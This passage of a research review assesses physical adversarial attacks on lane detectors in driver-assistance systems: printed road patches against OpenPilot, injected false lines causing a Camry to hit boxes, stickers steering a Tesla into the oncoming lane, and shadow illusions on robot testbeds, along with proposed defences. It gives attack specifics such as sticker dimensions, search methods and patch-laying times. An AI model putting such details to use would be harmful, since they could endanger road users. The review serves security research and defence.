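### A printed patch and a real camera

Sato and colleagues built a road at one-twelfth scale, so that a 3.6-metre highway lane became 30 centimetres wide. They printed an overhead picture of a real road on large sheets of paper and joined the sheets into a strip. On top they laid a patch that would measure 4.8 by 12 metres at full size, printed on an office laser printer. They mounted OpenPilot's official dashcam on a tripod, scaling down its position in a Toyota RAV4 to match the road.

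Because the camera was stationary and couldn't drift, the researchers compared steering angles. With the printed patch, OpenPilot steered 24.5° to the left, 4.7% more than the 23.4° in the matching frame of the digital attack. Without the patch, it steered 0.9° to the right.

They then varied the light over 12 levels, from 15 lux (about sunrise) to 1,210 lux (midday under cloud). The steering angle stayed between 20° and 24° to the left. It also stayed above 23.4° across 45 camera positions at different distances and sideways offsets.

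This is good evidence that the pattern still works when printed and captured by a camera. But the brightest light tested was far dimmer than direct sunlight, which can exceed 50,000 lux on a sunny day. Because the camera adjusts its exposure, glare, hard shadows and wet asphalt may matter more than brightness, and two studio lights reproduce them poorly. All the results also come from a single pattern.

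The steering angles overstate the danger on a road because they are what the controller requests, and the car can turn its steering by only 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. Reaching 23.4° would take about 0.94 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels 27 metres. If a 12-metre patch began 7 metres ahead, as in the replay trials, the car would have passed it by then. Patches of that length succeeded in about two-thirds of the replay scenarios, even though the controller can request angles this large.

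The fixed camera is also a limitation, because OpenPilot's detector uses information from earlier frames and here every frame was nearly the same. Sato and colleagues also recorded videos in which the viewing angle changed while the detector ran, which partly answers this, but those videos lack the vibration and motion blur of a car at highway speed.

An attacker would also have to get a full-size patch onto the road. Sato and colleagues tested a version in eight separate pieces, which succeeded in up to 93.8% of attacks in replay. From videos of adhesive road patches, they estimate that two people could lay each piece in 5 to 10 seconds, or all eight in 40 to 80 seconds. It is unclear how accurately the pieces could be aligned in that time.

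### A real car with false lane lines

For their road test, Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry. They injected false lane lines into the software at the lane detector's output instead of placing a patch on the road. The false lines came from a simulated attack at the same speed, about 28 mph (45 km/h).

The test took place in daylight on a rarely used dead-end road with a double yellow line. The researchers placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane to stand in for a barrier or oncoming traffic. The car hit the boxes in all 10 attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in 10 normal runs. Ten collisions in ten runs are compatible with a true collision rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, and all ten runs used the same stretch of road.

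The most useful result concerns the car's safety features, which the earlier simulator runs had left out.

| Feature | Provided by | Response in the 10 attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | OpenPilot | None |
| Adaptive cruise control | OpenPilot | None |
| Forward collision warning | Toyota | Five warnings, on average 0.46 seconds before impact |
| Automatic emergency braking | Toyota | None |

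The lane departure warning failed because it relied on the same false lane lines as the steering. Adaptive cruise control had no vehicle ahead to respond to. The collision warnings came when the car was about 6 metres from the boxes, too late for most drivers to react. According to Toyota's manual, the emergency brakes engage only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids sudden stops in normal driving.

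Cardboard boxes may have been a hard test for the Camry's emergency braking system, though. These systems are built mainly to detect vehicles and pedestrians, and cardboard reflects radar poorly, so the car might have braked for a real truck.

The injected lines probably did not respond to the car's movements either. A patch can lose its effect as the car drifts, but a prepared sequence of lines continues regardless. The sequence may also fit a real car less well than the simulated one it was made for, so it's hard to say whether injection made the attack stronger or weaker.

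The miniature-road experiment tested how a printed pattern affects the detector's output, and the Camry experiment tested whether detector output can lead to a collision. Together they are reasonable evidence that the whole attack would work, but only if a moving camera captures the patch about as well as a stationary one.

### Stickers on a Tesla's road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. The tests combined a moving car, its own camera and real markings on the ground, but took place at a crossroads where the lane lines stop. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) describe the method more fully, for the same car model and software version, in *Too Good to Be Safe: Tricking Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving with Crafted Perturbations*.

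The researchers reverse-engineered Autopilot to find where camera images entered the lane detector and where its results came out. They could then submit altered images and read the output, but they had no gradients, so this was a black-box attack. They scored each candidate sticker $x$ by

$$S(x) = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{sticker}}(x)},$$

where $V_{\text{lane}}$ adds up the detector's confidence over the pixels of the false lane line, and $V_{\text{sticker}}$ adds up the extra brightness over the pixels of the sticker. A high score means a strong false line from a mark that people would hardly notice.

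The best search method was particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best solutions found so far. On five camera images, the best stickers averaged 2 centimetres wide and 93 centimetres long. They were only 17 brightness levels (out of 255) lighter than the ground and lay about 12.6 metres ahead of the camera.

Jing and colleagues put white stickers 1 centimetre wide on the ground and drove towards them. The detector reported a false line both for a single 1.5-metre strip and for two 40-centimetre strips with a gap between them. This happened in bright and dark conditions, and the effect was strongest when the strips ran parallel to the car's direction of travel.

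In a road test by Jing and colleagues, stickers at a crossroads caused a self-steering car to move 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane at just over 40 km/h. The car then followed the road's centre line as its right-hand lane boundary and stayed on the wrong side. The paper shows one such drive frame by frame but gives no success rate over repeated runs.

They estimate that the car moved those 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds, faster than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react. This estimate can't be right for a car that starts out straight, which would need a sideways acceleration of about 1.2 g, more than ordinary tyres can normally provide. It matches a car already travelling at 30° to the road. At 0.3 g, still a sharp swerve, a car that starts out straight would take about 1.9 seconds to move that far. An alert driver could react within that time, but the car would already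 be about 2.5 metres off course.

### Good at finding lines, including false ones

Keen Lab also tried to make Autopilot miss a real lane line. Heavy digital noise around the line worked, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches on the road around a real line removed it from the car's display, but the researchers thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that the lane detector was robust against this attack and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

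If they were right, the same training may also have made the sticker attack more effective. A detector that can complete a worn line from a few flecks of paint can also mistake a few pieces of tape for one. Jing and colleagues likewise attribute the error to the detector's sensitivity rather than a lack of ability. Neither study compared Autopilot with a detector trained only on clean lines, so the link is plausible but unproven. This possibility is a good reason to test hardened detectors for both missed lines and false ones.

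The crossroads result is weak evidence about roads with clear markings. Sato and colleagues note that the line of stickers was less than 5 metres long. Even their solid white line, drawn along 12 metres of road between real lane lines, rarely worked against OpenPilot in replay.

Tesla's software version 2018.24 fixed the vulnerability that had given the researchers control of Autopilot's computer. But in its reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla called the stickers "not a real-world concern", arguing that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. Jing and colleagues report that Tesla confirmed the effect on the car but mentioned no plan to fix it. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on later Tesla software.

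Jing and colleagues suggest several defences without testing them, including adding attacked images to the training data and rejecting lines that are too thin. The thinness check looks easy to build. For example, if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 1-centimetre sticker 12.6 metres ahead appears less than one pixel wide, while a 10-centimetre lane line appears about eight pixels wide. An attacker could evade the check with a wider sticker, but drivers would be more likely to notice it.

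### Shadows on a tabletop road

Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four LanEvil routes on a sand table, a tabletop model of a road layout. They used an overhead lamp to cast shadows and textured pieces to imitate road damage. LaneATT steered JetBot, a small two-wheel-drive robot, while vision-language models sent commands to LIMO, a larger robot. A run succeeded if the robot finished the route without a collision.

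| Successful runs out of 10 | JetBot, no illusion | JetBot, illusion | LIMO, no illusion | LIMO, illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Route 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Route 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Route 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it appears on every route. But the table combines shadows and road damage, so it can't show which did more harm. LIMO also failed 17 of its 40 runs with no illusion present, which makes it a poor proxy for a working car.

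JetBot's steering probably made the illusions more harmful than they would be to a car. Every half second, the robot turned left, turned right or went straight, depending on which part of the image contained the lane centre. One bad image could therefore send it the wrong way for half a second, whereas OpenPilot would receive ten new frames in that time and could change its steering only gradually. The published rule turns the robot right when the lane centre is on the left of the image, but this is presumably a misprint, since JetBot completed 80% of its normal runs.

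Zhang and colleagues also compared 50 frames from matching positions in the simulator and on the sand table. LaneATT's accuracy was 71.1% on the rendered frames and 69.6% on the table. They take this as confirmation that the simulator copies the table faithfully, which is probably true of the layout. But the table is a simplified copy of a road, so the close match does not show that either one resembles real asphalt in sunlight.

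The 1,400 road photographs that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 are better evidence for the rendered results. The photographs support the broad ranking of illusions but not the exact losses, because those with and without illusions came from different drives.

The detector was not controlling a car in the photograph tests, so they did not test steering. The 2024 paper mentions one drive in a real car with its driver assistance switched on, during which a shadow caused a noticeable steering deviation. The car had not yet been released, and a confidentiality agreement kept the researchers from naming it. The paper does not give the size of the deviation, the number of runs or a comparison drive, so the result is anecdotal. In 2026 the researchers still listed tests on more production cars as future work.

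### No physical patch test of a hardened detector

It appears that no one has published a test of a hardened lane detector against a printed patch. Sato and colleagues tested their five image filters only in replay and left adversarial training to future work. The sand-table trials used LaneATT and vision-language models, and their description does not mention MIDA, the group's own training method.

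The nearest case may be Keen Lab's attempt to hide a real line from Autopilot, if Tesla had trained the detector on damaged lines. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) is also close. It reports testing its attack on two physical vehicles and finding that it withstands various defences. However, the attacker corrupts the training data so that an everyday object, such as a traffic cone, later triggers a false detection. Resistance to such a trigger is weak evidence of resistance to a patch optimised against a clean model.

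Digital tests could easily overstate the robustness of an adversarially trained detector. A digitally pasted patch may have slightly sharper edges than the surrounding image, or lack its noise. During training, the detector could learn to recognise these traces and ignore the patch's contents. It would then look robust in digital tests but fail against a printed patch, which lacks these traces because it is captured through the same lens and sensor as the rest of the road.

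Digital tests could also be too pessimistic. A patch that barely fools a hardened detector may depend on precise shades of grey that a printer or a dirty windscreen would distort. The undefended OpenPilot produced nearly the same steering angle for the printed patch as for the digital one, but that attack was much stronger than it needed to be. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, or how much accuracy a hardened detector would lose on real, worn lane markings.

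Researchers could start with the miniature road, which would be cheap. They could print several patches optimised for an ordinary detector, several for its hardened version, and plain grey ones as controls, then photograph them all from the same positions. Using several patterns would help because a single one could succeed or fail by luck. The test would expose a detector that had only learned to spot digitally pasted patches, though it would not show whether a car leaves its lane.

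### What current systems steer by

A more robust lane detector protects a car only if the car uses the detector's output to steer. The older OpenPilot versions that Sato and colleagues attacked steered partly by detected lane lines, but the 2025 design that Goff and colleagues describe uses them only for display.

The DRP success rates therefore can't be carried over to that design. Hardening only the lane-line output, or checking each line with a second network as Xu and colleagues did, would mostly protect the display. To protect the steering, developers would have to train the network to keep predicting the right path when an attack targets the path prediction.

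The newer design may be easier to attack in one respect, because an attacker could optimise the predicted path directly. Sato and colleagues note that earlier attacks on end-to-end driving networks did this with the steering angle. Liang and colleagues saw a DRP patch bend the predicted path of an older OpenPilot version along with its lane lines. Comma.ai has since changed both the network and its training, so their result shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

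The change also means that tests of newer versions have to measure the predicted path or the steering angle. The shadow attack produced false lane lines in OpenPilot v0.9.5 on a miniature road, but false lines alone don't show that a car steering by a predicted path would go off course. The lane lines might still be useful as a check. If a patch bent the path but left the lines correct, a departure warning based on the lines could sound, which didn't happen in the Camry test. However, an attacker could try to bend both, since both come from the same network.

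It is less clear what other production cars use to steer. Keen Lab found that Autopilot's steering at the crossroads depended entirely on lane recognition from camera images, but it tested the 2018 software. Sato and colleagues expected Tesla's and General Motors' closed systems to be vulnerable, but only because neural networks usually are. Simpler lane-centering systems probably still follow detected lines, so the older results remain more relevant to them.

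Checking the camera's result against independent data could help with either design. Sato and colleagues suggest using a detailed map or LiDAR, which can detect lane paint by how it reflects laser light. They considered maps more realistic for ordinary cars because a LiDAR unit for driving typically cost at least $4,000 at the time. But a deviation of only 0.285 metres is enough for a DRP attack to succeed on a local road, so the car's position would have to be measured more precisely than that. Otherwise the check would miss the attack or raise false alarms on clean roads.
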